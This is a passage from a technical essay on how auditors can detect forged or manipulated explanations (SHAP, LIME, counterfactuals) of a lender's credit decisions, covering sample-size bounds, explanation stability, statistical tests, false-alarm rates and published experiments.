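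The two bounds are too far apart for an auditor to plan with. If λ is one in a million, the threshold is 20% and the tolerances are 1%, the constants from the proofs imply that the auditor needs at least 13,000 cases and that 33 trillion are certain to be enough.

### The three spheres

The size of the regions depends on the data and the explanation method. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct an example in which linear explanations can be accurate only in tiny regions. All data points lie on three spheres with the same centre and almost the same radius. The model approves everyone on the inner and outer spheres and refuses everyone on the middle one. Each explanation consists of a ball and a linear rule, which divides the ball with a flat cut. In a large ball, the spheres curve away from any flat cut, so the rule is often wrong. A flat cut can be accurate in a small ball, but in high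 dimensions such a ball contains hardly any data points.

According to their theorem, either an explanation for a person on the outer sphere is wrong for at least a sixth of the people in its ball, or the ball contains at most 3^(1−*d*) of the population, where *d* is the number of features. That limit is about 5 people in 100,000 for 10 features and 9 in 10 billion for 20. Ignoring constant factors, an auditor would need on the order of 20,000 cases for 10 features and a billion for 20.

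However, the proof in the July 2024 preprint does not support these numbers. It requires a spherical cap extending 60 degrees from its centre to cover *at most* 3^(1−*d*) of the sphere, but the cited lemma shows that the cap covers *at least* that much. The regions may be much larger if the cap's true size replaces the printed bound.

| Features | Printed bound | True size of the cap |
|---|---|---|
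| 10 | 1 person in 20,000 | 1 in 17 |
| 20 | 1 in 1.2 billion | 1 in 95 |
| 100 | 1 in 2 × 10⁴⁷ | 1 in 20 million |

The printed bound could still be true, but it would need a different proof. The corrected bound also shrinks exponentially, so the example still shows that accurate linear explanations can be impossible to check in practice when there are hundreds of features, but it doesn't show this for a lender that uses 20 features.

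Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect the regions to be extremely small for images, because an explanation usually highlights pixels in one picture and would hardly fit any other. They accept that Anchors can give checkable explanations for tables with few features. Their conclusion that collectives of users can never audit explanations is therefore stronger than their results support.

### What the lower bound does not cover

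The theorem covers yes-or-no decisions, although Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg note that the lower bound also applies to models with more complex outputs. It assumes data with some continuous variation, such as exact weight or income. If every feature has only a few possible values, identical applicants recur and the auditor may find matches easily. The theorem doesn't cover Shapley values, so it doesn't determine how many SHAP letters an auditor needs.

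The bound is also a worst case. It guarantees that some provider can fool the auditor, but a typical provider might not. Because λ is the size of the smallest region, a single unusual applicant can make it tiny even if nearly all other explanations are easy to check.

Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues avoid that last problem in *Learning Conditional Averages* (2026). They study how many random cases an auditor needs to estimate the average decision in each person's region, a problem that includes auditing Anchors. The number depends on the size of the largest group of people in which nobody is in another's region. They count only groups in which each person's region contains both decisions, or whose decisions the auditor cannot predict from what it knows about the model. If the largest group without this restriction has 100 people, at most 2% of the population can have regions smaller than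 1 in 10,000, and the auditor can ignore them with little loss of accuracy. The auditor still needs many cases when there are many small, separate regions, so the result supports Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's general point.

The bounds also apply only to auditors who want to measure what share of explanations are bad. Finding a single contradiction takes far fewer cases, because every pair of cases is another chance for one to fall in the other's region. For the same reason, a group of 23 people probably includes two with the same birthday. If every region contains one person in a million, the first such pair will turn up after roughly 1,000 cases. If the rules are also wrong for a sixth of the people they cover, the first contradiction will turn up after about 2,400. One contradiction is enough to refute a lender's claim that its rule has no exceptions. But most explanation methods are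 meant to give only approximate rules, and one exception to an approximate rule proves little.

### Choosing the neighbours

An auditor that can submit its own cases can generate neighbours inside the region, so the size of the region no longer matters. About 150 queries are then enough to estimate the local loss of one explanation to within 10 percentage points with 90% confidence, however many features there are. To judge the provider as a whole, the auditor could check 150 randomly chosen letters with 400 queries each. These 60,000 queries replace what might have been billions of random cases, provided the lender treats invented applicants like real ones.

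The invented applicants also have to resemble the real population, because the local loss is a share of real people. An auditor who spreads queries evenly over a region may mostly test combinations of income and tenure that nobody has. Bressan and colleagues prove that their estimation problem can remain hard even if the auditor knows the model completely, because the auditor still has to learn how people are distributed within each region. The choice of population can also change which explanation method looks best. When Dasgupta and colleagues divided the Adult test data into two groups with different proportions of high earners, the most consistent method was Anchors in one group and rounded SHAP values in the other.

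To generate neighbours, the auditor also needs to know where the region ends, which gradients and LIME don't specify. In *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024) start from one explanation and use queries to search for the largest box around the person in which the explanation remains accurate with high probability. If the box is tiny, the explanation describes little beyond that one person. This doesn't by itself make the explanation false, because the provider never claimed that it applied more widely.

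*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) shows that without such promises or other assumptions about the model, a gradient gives no information about the model's other decisions, because a smooth function can have any slope at one point and take almost any values elsewhere. SHAP values and Anchors are similarly uninformative about decision trees of unlimited size. They become informative if the tree is known to be shallow, and gradients do if the function is known to change slowly. If the provider commits to neither a simple model nor a stable explanation, checking more neighbours can't reveal a contradiction.

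A counterfactual explanation does imply something that can be checked. It gives the closest input that would have received the opposite decision, so every closer input should get the same decision as the applicant. *XAudit* shows that one such explanation is enough to tell whether a linear model uses a certain feature. If group could take any value between 0 and 1, the closest approved input to B, who is (2, 2, 1), would be about (2.14, 2.07, 0.79). The change in group from 1 to 0.79 shows that the lender uses it.

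This shortcut works only if the lender answers honestly. To hide the role of group, the lender could name (2.4, 2.2, 1), which it would also approve but which is farther from B. The auditor would then have to test the implied claim that the lender refuses everyone closer to B. The lender would approve about a fifth of the possible inputs within that distance, so about five random queries should produce a contradiction. An auditor who could not make queries would have to wait for real applicants almost identical to B.

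Guarantees for chosen neighbours can be as pessimistic as those for random ones. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) fits linear explanations to samples around a chosen person. On the Adult dataset, about 1,000 samples were enough in practice, but the guarantee requires around 100 billion, mostly because it must hold for every possible explanation of a given length and for the worst possible data. The experiment was about computing explanations rather than auditing them, but it is a reason not to assume that a check needs as many points as the theory requires.

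The provider could also do part of the work. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) describes how a model owner can prove a claim about the average result of a yes-or-no test on generated data. Detecting a gap of size *g* between the claim and the truth takes on the order of 1/*g*² evaluations by the owner, but only 1/*g* by the auditor. Ignoring constants, a gap of 1 percentage point requires about 10,000 evaluations by the owner and 100 by the auditor. The paper does not discuss explanations, but local loss is also the average of a yes-or-no test, which checks whether the rule gives the wrong decision. A lender could therefore use such a protocol to prove that its rules are accurate, if it first agreed with the auditor on the regions and on how to generate realistic applicants inside them.

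## How much honest explanations differ, and how often a test raises a false alarm

An auditor with enough neighbours must decide how far their explanations can differ before it suspects the provider. Most machine-learning models are not linear, and their honest explanations often differ between neighbours. With a linear score and a single baseline, tenure would count the same for A and B.

Suppose the lender changes its score to

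$$\text{score} = 2 \times \text{income} + \text{tenure} - 1.5 \times \text{tenure} \times \text{group}$$

A longer tenure now raises the score of applicants outside the group and slightly lowers the score of those in it. The baseline applicant still scores 3, A scores 6 and B scores 3, and A's attributions are still (2, 1, 0). For B, switching tenure from 1 to 2 adds 1 point if group is still 0 and subtracts 0.5 points if group is already 1, so the Shapley value of tenure is 0.25. Switching group lowers the score by 1.5 points before the change in tenure and by 3 points after it, so the Shapley value of group is −2.25. The honest letter to B is therefore (2, 0.25, −2.25). A and B have the same tenure, but their attributions for it differ by 0.75 even though neither explanation was manipulated.

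### Why neighbours disagree

For gradients, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation*, derive the size of the disagreement. If two inputs differ by a small step Δ*x*, their gradients differ by approximately

$$\Delta\phi \approx H\,\Delta x$$

*H* is the Hessian, a table of how much the slope for each feature changes when another feature changes. In a linear model every entry is 0. In the new loan model, the entry for tenure and group is −1.5 and all the others are 0. Going from A to B raises group by 1, so the slope for tenure drops from 1 to −0.5.

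A similar limit applies to Shapley values. Suppose a model's output never changes by more than *L* times the distance between two inputs. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (2022) proves that the Shapley values of the two inputs then differ by at most 2√*d* × *L* times that distance, where *d* is the number of features. The steepest slope of the new loan model between the baseline and B is about 3.7, so A's and B's letters could be up to 13 apart. This limit is correct but far too high to use as an alarm level, because the two letters are only 2.4 apart and the forged letter is only 3 away from A's.

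The explanation method's settings matter too. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, and C-LIME is a version of LIME for continuous features. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) shows that, for both methods, the upper limit on how much explanations differ between neighbours is inversely proportional to the width of the noise. A provider can halve this limit by doubling the width, without changing the model, so an alarm level that suits one setting may be wrong for another.

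*Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) argues against treating such disagreements as a fault in the explanation. A model can reach the same decision on two inputs that look alike to a person, yet process them differently. Truthful explanations then have to differ. With only two possible decisions, even random reasoning would give both inputs the same decision half the time.

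To demonstrate this without relying on any attribution method, the researchers built a two-part classifier for sentences from film reviews. One part selects about 20% of the words, and the other decides from those words alone whether the sentence is positive, so the selected words show what information the decision used. The researchers then replaced a tenth of the words with synonyms, looking for versions that kept the decision but changed the selection. For 31.8% of the sentences, they found a version whose selected words did not overlap with the original selection. This rose to 50.5% when they replaced a fifth of the words.

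They searched for the worst rewording of each sentence, and a model that can use so few words may switch between them more readily than an ordinary model. So the percentages don't measure how often the explanations of ordinary neighbours disagree. But they do show that when similar inputs get the same decision and different explanations, an auditor can't conclude that an explanation is false.

### Measurements on similar inputs

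Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, made one of the earliest attempts to measure the disagreement. Their local Lipschitz estimate divides the distance between two explanations by the distance between the inputs, and takes the largest value within a small radius ε:

$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{\|x' - x\| \le \epsilon} \frac{\|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|}{\|x - x'\|}$$

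They trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, on standard tabular datasets. They then used a search algorithm to look for the neighbour within a radius of 0.1 that gave the largest ratio for each test case in a sample (200 cases according to the text, 100 according to a caption). They also tested image classifiers, including a network that gave the same breed probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307 for two nearly identical photographs of a dog, although the gradients highlighted very different pixels. Overall, LIME and SHAP were less stable than the gradient-based methods, but both were stable on a simple linear classifier.

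An auditor can't use these results to set an alarm level. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that no single value is right for every purpose. Their search also picks out the worst neighbour, whereas randomly chosen letters mostly contain ordinary ones. The ratio is also unreliable when the explanation method is itself random. If two runs of LIME differ by 0.1 by chance, two neighbours 0.01 apart get a ratio of 10, and the ratio grows as the neighbours get closer.

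LIME is also unsteady in other measurements, but the results for SHAP are mixed. In *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021), SHAP had the best local Lipschitz values on logistic regression and naive Bayes, two simple kinds of model whose workings are known. LIME was the least robust method overall but also the most accurate, so a provider who switches to a steadier method may get less accurate explanations. In *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025), which used a neural network, both LIME and SHAP had average robustness scores below 0.5 on bank and home-credit data, which the paper classes as highly unstable.

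For images, part of the apparent instability comes from how researchers measure it. The usual measure is top-*k* overlap, the share of the *k* most important pixels that two explanations have in common. In *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2024) added small random changes to photographs and compared the explanations before and after. They also tried a more tolerant measure, which counts a pixel as matched if it moved by no more than three pixels in either direction.

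| Method | Exact overlap | Overlap within three pixels | Exact overlap after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.17 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.19 |

DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients measure each pixel's contribution relative to a baseline image. Training on images altered to fool the model, called adversarial training, reduced the exact overlap for two of the three methods here, although it is supposed to make models less sensitive to small changes.

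More than 60% of the top pixels changed even though nobody was trying to change them, so an auditor who expected a high exact overlap would accuse every honest provider. Most of the pixels had moved only slightly. When Kamath and colleagues showed people pairs of explanations, about 70% of the answers fitted the measure that tolerates small shifts better than the exact one. Tables have no neighbouring pixels, but they often have closely related features, such as income and savings, whose attributions an auditor could add up before comparing letters.

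### Running the same explanation twice

Honest explanations of the same input can differ. Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues (2023), in *Shaping Up SHAP*, call a method stable if repeated runs on one input agree, and robust if similar inputs get similar explanations. An unstable method can't be robust, because its explanations differ even for identical inputs.

LIME is unstable because it draws new random variants of the input every time it runs. *S-LIME* (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one case, asking each time for the five most important features. Only three features appeared in every explanation, and their order varied.

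Kernel SHAP, the version of SHAP that works with any model, has a similar problem when it can't try every set of switched features. With 15 features there are 32,768 sets. If it is limited to 1,200, Kernel SHAP tries all 240 sets that switch one or two features, or all but one or two, and picks the other 960 at random. Kelodjou and colleagues changed it to also try the whole next layer, the 910 sets that switch three features or all but three, so it picks only 50 at random. If the limit is exactly enough for complete layers, the explanation comes out the same every time.

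A stable explanation can still be inaccurate. Explanations computed with the smallest budget tested in this way matched exact SHAP values almost perfectly on housing data. On credit-card client data, they accounted for almost none of the variation in a random forest's exact values (average R² of 0.02).

Their main measurement of instability is hard to interpret. They explained one case 20 times, with four features per explanation, and divided the number of features that appeared in every explanation by the number that appeared in at least one. They report a result of 0.74, which this calculation can't produce. If all the explanations have the same features, the result is 1. If even one differs, at most three features appear in every explanation and at least five appear overall, so the result is at most 0.6. The 0.74 is presumably an average over several cases or pairs of explanations.

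In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) ran several methods 50 times on each of 50 cases from four datasets. On two of the datasets, SHAP gave practically the same values every time. On the other two, its attributions varied enough to change the ranking of the less important features. LIME was generally less stable.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, found larger differences when they also resampled the background data, the people whose values SHAP uses to fill in missing features. They used 100 background cases, a common choice in SHAP's own tutorials. In their main example, a model refuses a loan with high confidence. In one run, the main factors are the credit amount, existing credit lines and the loan's duration. In another run with the same model and applicant, they are savings, the current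 account and credit history. Explanations also changed in this way for other high-confidence predictions, so an auditor can't avoid the problem by ignoring borderline applicants.

Kernel SHAP forces the attributions to satisfy the sum rule in every run, so for a given background, sampling error can only move credit from one feature to another. The lender also moved credit between features in the forged letter, so checking the total detects neither the sampling error nor the forgery.

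### Choosing what to compare

The auditor bases its judgement on a number called the test statistic. The distance between two letters is one option. Another is rank correlation, which compares the order of the features and runs from 1 (same order) to −1 (reverse order). Top-*k* overlap compares only the top *k* features. The results for A and B depend heavily on which statistic the auditor picks. In each row of this table, A's letter is (2, 1, 0) and the inputs are 1 apart, so dividing by the distance between inputs changes nothing.

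| B's letter | Distance from A's letter | Rank correlation, by size | Rank correlation, with signs | Top-2 overlap | Difference in tenure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, linear model: (2, 1, −3) | 3.00 | −0.50 | 1.00 | 1 of 2 | 0.00 |
| Honest, new model: (2, 0.25, −2.25) | 2.37 | −0.50 | 1.00 | 1 of 2 | 0.75 |
| Forged: (2, −2, 0) | 3.00 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 2 of 2 | 3.00 |

If the auditor ranks features by the size of their attributions and ignores the signs, the forged letter agrees with A's letter better than either honest letter does. This is because the honest letters include a large effect of group that A's letter doesn't have, and the forger removed that effect. Studies of stability usually rank features by size alone, as the one by Hwang and colleagues does. To detect this kind of omission, the auditor should keep the signs or look only at features on which the neighbours are equal.

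Ranks also exaggerate small differences. In B's honest explanation under the new model, group ranks just ahead of income, with attributions of 2.25 and 2 in absolute value. Because the three attributions must add up to 0, income overtakes group whenever sampling error pushes the attribution of tenure below 0. If the lender estimated the values by sampling, with a typical error of 0.25 in tenure, this would happen in about one run in six.

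With more than two letters, the auditor can measure the spread within a neighbourhood. For feature *m* and *k* letters, the average difference between pairs is

$$S_m = \frac{2}{k(k-1)} \sum_{r<s} \left| \phi_m^{(r)} - \phi_m^{(s)} \right|$$

Hwang and colleagues use this measure for repeated runs on one input, but it works equally well for neighbours. Kendall's *W*, which *BayLIME* (2020) uses to compare repeated LIME explanations, is the equivalent measure for rankings. It is 1 if all the explanations put the features in the same order and 0 if there is no agreement. It does not measure how large the attributions are.

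An unusually small spread can be suspicious too. A lender who sends everybody the same explanation would have a spread of 0, while an honest lender who uses LIME would almost certainly have some variation. An auditor who wants to catch both unusually small and unusually large spreads needs a lower and an upper limit.

### From a statistic to a test

The simplest way to set a limit is to measure how much honest explanations differ. The auditor trains some models, computes their attributions honestly, calculates the statistic for many neighbourhoods and sets the limit at the 95th percentile. About 5% of honestly explained neighbourhoods should then raise a false alarm. This works only if the provider's model, explanation method, settings and applicants resemble the auditor's. If the auditor trained only linear models, its limit for tenure would be 0, and it would wrongly accuse the honest lender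 with the new score.

How stable LIME is on a dataset depends a lot on the type of model. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) measured LIME's stability on several datasets with two kinds of classifier. The two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.43, compared with 0.88 for the explanation method that the paper proposes. LIME may therefore be stable on a dataset with one classifier but unstable on the same dataset with another.

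A conformal p-value makes the comparison with honest models more precise. The auditor needs *n* honest reference sets, each consisting of the explanations of a few neighbours from an honest model. If *s* is the statistic for the provider's set and *s*ᵢ is the statistic for reference set *i*, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s\}}{n + 1}$$

If the provider is honest and its set is exchangeable with the reference sets, meaning that each of the *n* + 1 sets is equally likely to have the largest statistic, the probability of a p-value of 0.05 or less is at most 5%, whatever the statistic's distribution. With 99 reference sets, the p-value can't be below 0.01, however strange the provider's letters are. The 5% limit applies to the average over possible collections of reference sets. For a particular collection of 99 sets, the actual false-alarm rate could be 2% or 9%.

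A permutation test needs no reference models. Suppose ten applicants all have an income of 2 and a tenure of 2, and five of them belong to the group. The auditor calculates the size of the difference in average tenure attribution between members and non-members, then does the same for all 252 ways of splitting the letters into two sets of five. If the real split gives the largest difference, and only the split that swaps the two sets matches it, the p-value is 2/252, or 0.8%. A and B alone can't produce a low p-value, because swapping them leaves the size of the difference unchanged.

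This test assumes that the letters would be exchangeable between the groups if the provider were honest. That is true of a lender who doesn't use group, if the applicants are alike in everything else the model uses. It isn't true of the honest lender with the new score, who reports 1 for non-members and 0.25 for members and so gets the lowest possible p-value every time. A permutation test can therefore refute the claim "we do not use group", but it can't show that a lender who openly reports an effect of group is lying.

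The auditor could also compare a large number of letters with a large number of honest explanations. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a common two-sample test, measures the largest gap between the shares of the two samples that fall below the same value. With 200 independent letters in each sample, a gap of about 14 percentage points is significant at the 5% level; with 20,000, a gap of 1.4 points is enough. Samples that large will reveal harmless differences between any two lenders. If a lender forged 1% of its letters, the forgeries would create a gap of at most 1 point on average, which even 20,000 letters would usually not be enough to detect, so two-sample tests are better suited to manipulations that affect a large part of the population.

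### Letters that count more than once

Most of these calculations assume that observations are independent, but neighbourhoods often aren't. If the auditor compares each letter with its ten nearest neighbours, then on average each letter appears in ten other letters' neighbourhoods. One odd but honest letter can then set off several alarms that look like separate evidence. Comparing all pairs is worse, because 100 letters make 4,950 pairs and each letter is in 99 of them. Hwang and colleagues give the same warning about their own data, in which five runs make ten pairs.

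Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, shows one way to handle this. The study generates several explanations for each of 120 people from the Adult census data, but treats each person as one observation. To calculate margins of error, it resamples whole people instead of single explanations. An auditor of neighbourhoods could do something similar by using groups of applicants that don't overlap, although this leaves fewer groups to test.

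Even independent tests produce false alarms if there are enough of them. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the probability that 100 independent honest neighbourhoods raise at least one alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 0.994$$

An honest provider would therefore almost always trigger at least one alarm in such an audit. If the neighbourhoods overlapped completely, there would in effect be only one test, and the probability of a false alarm would be 5%. With partial overlap, the probability is usually in between.

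To keep the probability of any false alarm at 5%, the auditor can lower the limit for each test to 0.05/100, or 0.0005. Holm's method, which Patel uses, is a little less strict. It requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/100, the next below 0.05/99 and so on, and stops at the first one that is too large. Both corrections remain valid when the tests are dependent, but with conformal tests they require many honest reference sets, at least 1,999 for a p-value of 0.0005.

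To find out whether the provider manipulates at all, the auditor can count alarms instead. An honest provider should cause about 5 alarms in 100 independent neighbourhoods, and 10 or more in about 3% of such audits. If the neighbourhoods overlap, a count of 10 is less unusual, because one odd letter may cause most of the alarms.

### What an alarm is worth

The false-alarm rate is the share of honest sets of explanations that a test flags as suspicious. The share of flagged sets that are really manipulated also depends on how common manipulation is. Suppose a regulator checks 10,000 sets, 1% of which are manipulated, using a test with 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate.

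| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulated | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Honest | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 575 flagged sets (14%) are manipulated. At the same power, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.8% for half of the flagged sets to be manipulated.

The regulator could test the 575 flagged sets again with new letters. If the errors in the two rounds were independent, about 64 manipulated and 25 honest sets would fail twice, and 72% of the accusations would be correct. Retesting filters out sampling noise, but if the first alarm arose because an honest lender's model treats tenure differently for different groups, the new letters will contain the same difference and cause another alarm.

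Few published results include the rates the regulator needs for this calculation. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, Kamath and colleagues, and Conti and colleagues measure stability but don't set an alarm level for manipulation. Hwang and colleagues compare their results with randomly generated attributions and rankings, but say that exceeding this reference does not establish statistical significance. The reference also has little to do with honest explanations, since it shows how much artificial ones differ under chosen amounts of randomness.

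Patel comes closest to giving a false-alarm rate for comparing neighbours. Patel counts a change in an attribution as large if it exceeds 95% of the changes between runs on the same unaltered input, so the false-alarm rate for two ordinary runs is 5% by construction. But this limit accounts only for the randomness of the explanation method. Honest explanations of neighbouring points also differ because the model treats the points differently, so they would exceed the limit more than 5% of the time.

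Dasgupta and colleagues, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, prove error guarantees for random samples, but these concern the accuracy of an estimate, not the chance of accusing an honest provider. The ConsistencyChecker's probability is only as reliable as its reference models. KNN-CAD, which detects models that answer differently on artificial inputs, depends on a threshold. An incoherent pair needs no threshold, and it can't be a false alarm about the use of group if the feature list is complete and a single, unchanged model produced both explanations.

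### Drift and sharp boundaries

Data drift, a change in the population or the data over time, can cause many false alarms at once. Suppose the lender uses its original linear score, with the average applicant as the baseline. If average income rises from 1 to 1.5 and the lender updates the baseline, the income attribution of someone with an income of 2 falls from 2 to 1. Identical applicants before and after the update get different letters, although the model hasn't changed. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) lists such shifts among the causes of instability in SHAP, along with sampling and correlated features.

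Drift also undermines tests that rely on older honest explanations. The reference sets no longer resemble the current letters, so the 5% guarantee fails for all neighbourhoods at once. In the example, the auditor could recognise the cause because every applicant's income attribution falls by the same amount. With a more complicated model, the cause would be harder to recognise. It is safer to compare only letters from the same period and to ask the lender for the date of every change to the model or baseline. Retraining can change explanations even when the data stay the same. Hwang and colleagues found such differences between models trained with different random seeds, especially on small datasets.

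A lender might also change how it records the data. Patel tested this by sorting ages into 3, 5 or 10 bands and replacing each age with the middle of its band, without changing the model. Depending on the bands, between 0.8% and 5.8% of the 120 people got a different predicted class, while between 45% and 94% had a large change in the SHAP attribution of age and no change in class. A test based on the size of the attributions would have raised an alarm for many of these people. The order of the features stayed almost the same, so a test based on ranks would mostly have missed the change.

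The bands also create sharp boundaries between neighbours. With three equally wide bands, the model receives an age of 29.2 for everybody under about 41.3, and 53.5 for everybody in the next band. The auditor treats a 41-year-old and a 42-year-old as close neighbours, but their ages differ by about 24 years in the model's input. Decision trees and random forests contain many such boundaries even without bands.

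The cut-off for approval is another such step if the provider explains the decision instead of the score. If approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, the baseline applicant, who scores 3 and would be refused, has a value of 0. By the sum rule, every approved applicant's attributions then add up to 1 and every refused applicant's add up to 0. Suppose two applicants outside the group have scores of 3.99 and 4.01, and their incomes differ by 0.01. With three features, their attributions must be at least 1/√3, or about 0.58, apart. Dividing by the distance between the applicants gives a ratio of at least about 58, and this ratio grows without limit as applicants on opposite sides of the cut-off get closer to each other.

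The auditor could avoid these alarms by leaving out pairs with opposite decisions, but that would exclude A and B. Asking for attributions of the score is better, because scores of 3.99 and 4.01 can have almost identical explanations.

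## Experiments in which the auditor sees only reported decisions and explanations

Between 2019 and 2021, two groups of researchers tested checks that use only a provider's decisions and explanations. Le Merrer and Trédan counted incoherent pairs in a credit dataset. Schneider and colleagues forged explanations of text classifiers, then tried to detect the forgeries with a statistical test, a trained detector and human readers. Both groups used small neural networks. Schneider, Meske and Vlachos returned to creating and detecting such forgeries in *Deceptive XAI* (2024).

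### Searching credit records for incoherent pairs

German Credit is a standard dataset of 1,000 bank customers, each with 24 features and a label for good or bad credit risk. Le Merrer and Trédan treated four of the features as forbidden: employment, sex and status, age, and whether the customer is a foreigner. They trained 30 neural networks on all 24 features, and the networks classified about 77% of validation customers correctly.

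They then took 50 customers who were not in the networks' training data. In each customer's file, they replaced a forbidden feature with the value from each of the other 49 files, which gave 2,450 altered files. If a network's decision changed, the original and the altered file were an incoherent pair. They did this for each forbidden feature separately and for all four together.

| Replaced feature | Decisions changed (standard deviation between networks) | Pairs needed, as printed | Pairs needed for 99% | Pairs needed for 99.9% |
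|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 1.86% (1.48) | 490 | 246 | 368 |
| Sex and status | 0.27% (0.51) | 2,555 | 1,704 | 2,555 |
| Age | 1.40% (1.65) | 368 | 327 | 490 |
| Foreigner | 2.27% (2.17) | 301 | 201 | 301 |
| All four | 4.25% (3.13) | 160 | 107 | 160 |

The first two columns of numbers come from the paper, and the last two from a short calculation. If a pair is incoherent with probability *p*, then *n* independent pairs all fail to expose the lender with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. To bring this down to 1%, the auditor needs

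$$n = \frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln(1 - p)}$$

pairs, rounded up. For the rates in the table, that is between 107 and 1,704 pairs. Le Merrer and Trédan ask for 160 to 2,555, although they also aim for 99% confidence. Their five figures match the formula exactly if 0.001 takes the place of 0.01 and the results for employment and age trade places. The likely explanation is that they calculated the numbers for 99.9% confidence and mixed up two of the features. The search is therefore about a third shorter than they thought.

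In another respect it may be longer, because the rates are averages over 30 networks that differed a lot. For sex and status, the standard deviation is almost twice the mean, so a few networks probably account for most of the changed decisions. An auditor deals with one lender and doesn't know its rate. Suppose half of all lenders had a rate of 1.12% and the other half a rate of 7.38%, which gives the same mean and standard deviation as replacing all four features. After 107 pairs, the auditor would have missed 15% of these lenders instead of 1%. Getting down to 1% would take about 350 pairs, because nearly all the lenders still missed would have the low rate.

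The formula also assumes that each pair has an independent chance of being incoherent. At the lender, group changes the decision only for applicants whose income and tenure are worth at least 4 points but less than 7. If an auditor takes an applicant worth 10 points and replaces their group with that of 49 other people in turn, none of the 49 resulting pairs can be incoherent. An auditor does better to alter many different files once each. If the lender discloses scores, the auditor can start with the applicants who only just passed or failed.

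Le Merrer and Trédan also tried a cruder approach, in which they gave one forbidden feature a random value from its whole range, such as any age from 18 to 100. This changed 8.09% of the decisions, compared with an average of 1.45% when they replaced a single feature with another customer's value. At the higher rate, 55 pairs would be enough for 99% confidence. But many of the resulting files are improbable, and they warn that a provider may recognise them as artificial.

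All of these searches require the auditor to alter files and submit them. An auditor who sees only the letters has to wait until two real applicants agree on all 20 permitted features, and among 1,000 customers there may be no such pair. The rates in the table therefore apply only once the auditor has found matched applicants. Even then, the rates could be too high, because real matches would often have similar forbidden features too. For example, people who agree on 20 facts about their finances are more likely to be close in age than two people picked at random.

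Le Merrer and Trédan's experiment did not include any explanations. Its networks were ordinary credit models that used the four features. The results therefore measure how often an auditor could detect the lie if the owner of such a network denied using those features.

### Comparing reported explanations with those of imitations

The ConsistencyChecker, the test by Schneider and colleagues that uses reference models, doesn't need applicants who resemble each other. The auditor compares each reported explanation with honest explanations of the same decision, so it can use every letter it has collected.

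The auditor first trains several reference models to predict the provider's decisions. Each model gets a random portion of the collected cases, at least a third of them. For every case, the auditor then computes an attribution from each model for the decision that the provider reported, even if the model would have decided differently. Averaging these attributions over the models gives a typical honest explanation of each case. The deviation of a model *M* is the mean squared difference between its attributions and the typical ones:

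$$d(M) = \frac{1}{n\,|S|}\sum_{x \in S}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\phi_i^{M}(x) - \bar\phi_i(x)\big)^2$$

Here *S* is the set of cases and *n* is the number of features. The auditor calculates the same deviation for the provider's reported explanations and checks whether it is unusual among the reference models' deviations.

Suppose the auditor of the loan lender trains four reference models and looks only at B's letter.

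| Explanation of B's refusal | Income, tenure, group | Deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model 1 | (2.1, 1.1, −3.2) | 0.02 |
| Reference model 2 | (1.9, 0.9, −2.8) | 0.02 |
| Reference model 3 | (2.2, 1.2, −3.4) | 0.08 |
| Reference model 4 | (1.8, 0.8, −2.6) | 0.08 |
| Average of the four | (2, 1, −3) | none |
| Forged letter | (2, −2, 0) | 6.00 |

The mean deviation of the reference models is 0.05, and the deviation of the forged letter is 120 times as large. The auditor can see this without A's letter but needs enough decisions about other applicants to train the models.

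Schneider and colleagues also propose the UsefulnessChecker, which tests whether the explanations are good enough to predict the decisions. For each reference model, the auditor trains a classifier to predict the provider's decisions from that model's explanations. The auditor trains one more classifier to predict them from the provider's reported explanations. Each classifier is trained on 80% of the cases and tested on the rest. If the accuracy for the reported explanations is an outlier compared with the accuracies for the reference models, the reported explanations may be false.

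In this second test, the classifiers also received the original text, and they often learned to classify the text and ignore the attributions, so their accuracy hardly depended on the explanations. Schneider and colleagues changed the network to multiply each word's numerical representation by its attribution, which makes the attributions harder to ignore.

The UsefulnessChecker would not help detect the loan lender's forged letters, because the sum rule lets a classifier work out the decision from the total of any letter, whether it is forged or honest.

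### What the tests detected

Schneider and colleagues tried both tests on IMDB, a collection of film reviews that the model classifies as positive or negative, and Web of Science, a collection of abstracts of scientific papers from seven fields. Their classifiers correctly classified about 87% of the reviews and 75% of the abstracts. They explained the decisions with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients inside a neural network to calculate how strongly each part of the input supports the decision. They kept only the words that counted in favour of the decision.

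They forged these explanations in two ways. For an omission, they set the attributions of randomly chosen words to zero wherever the words appeared, until the deleted attributions made up a chosen percentage of the total. For noise, they multiplied every attribution by a random factor, which lies between 0.2 and 1.8 at a noise strength of 0.8.

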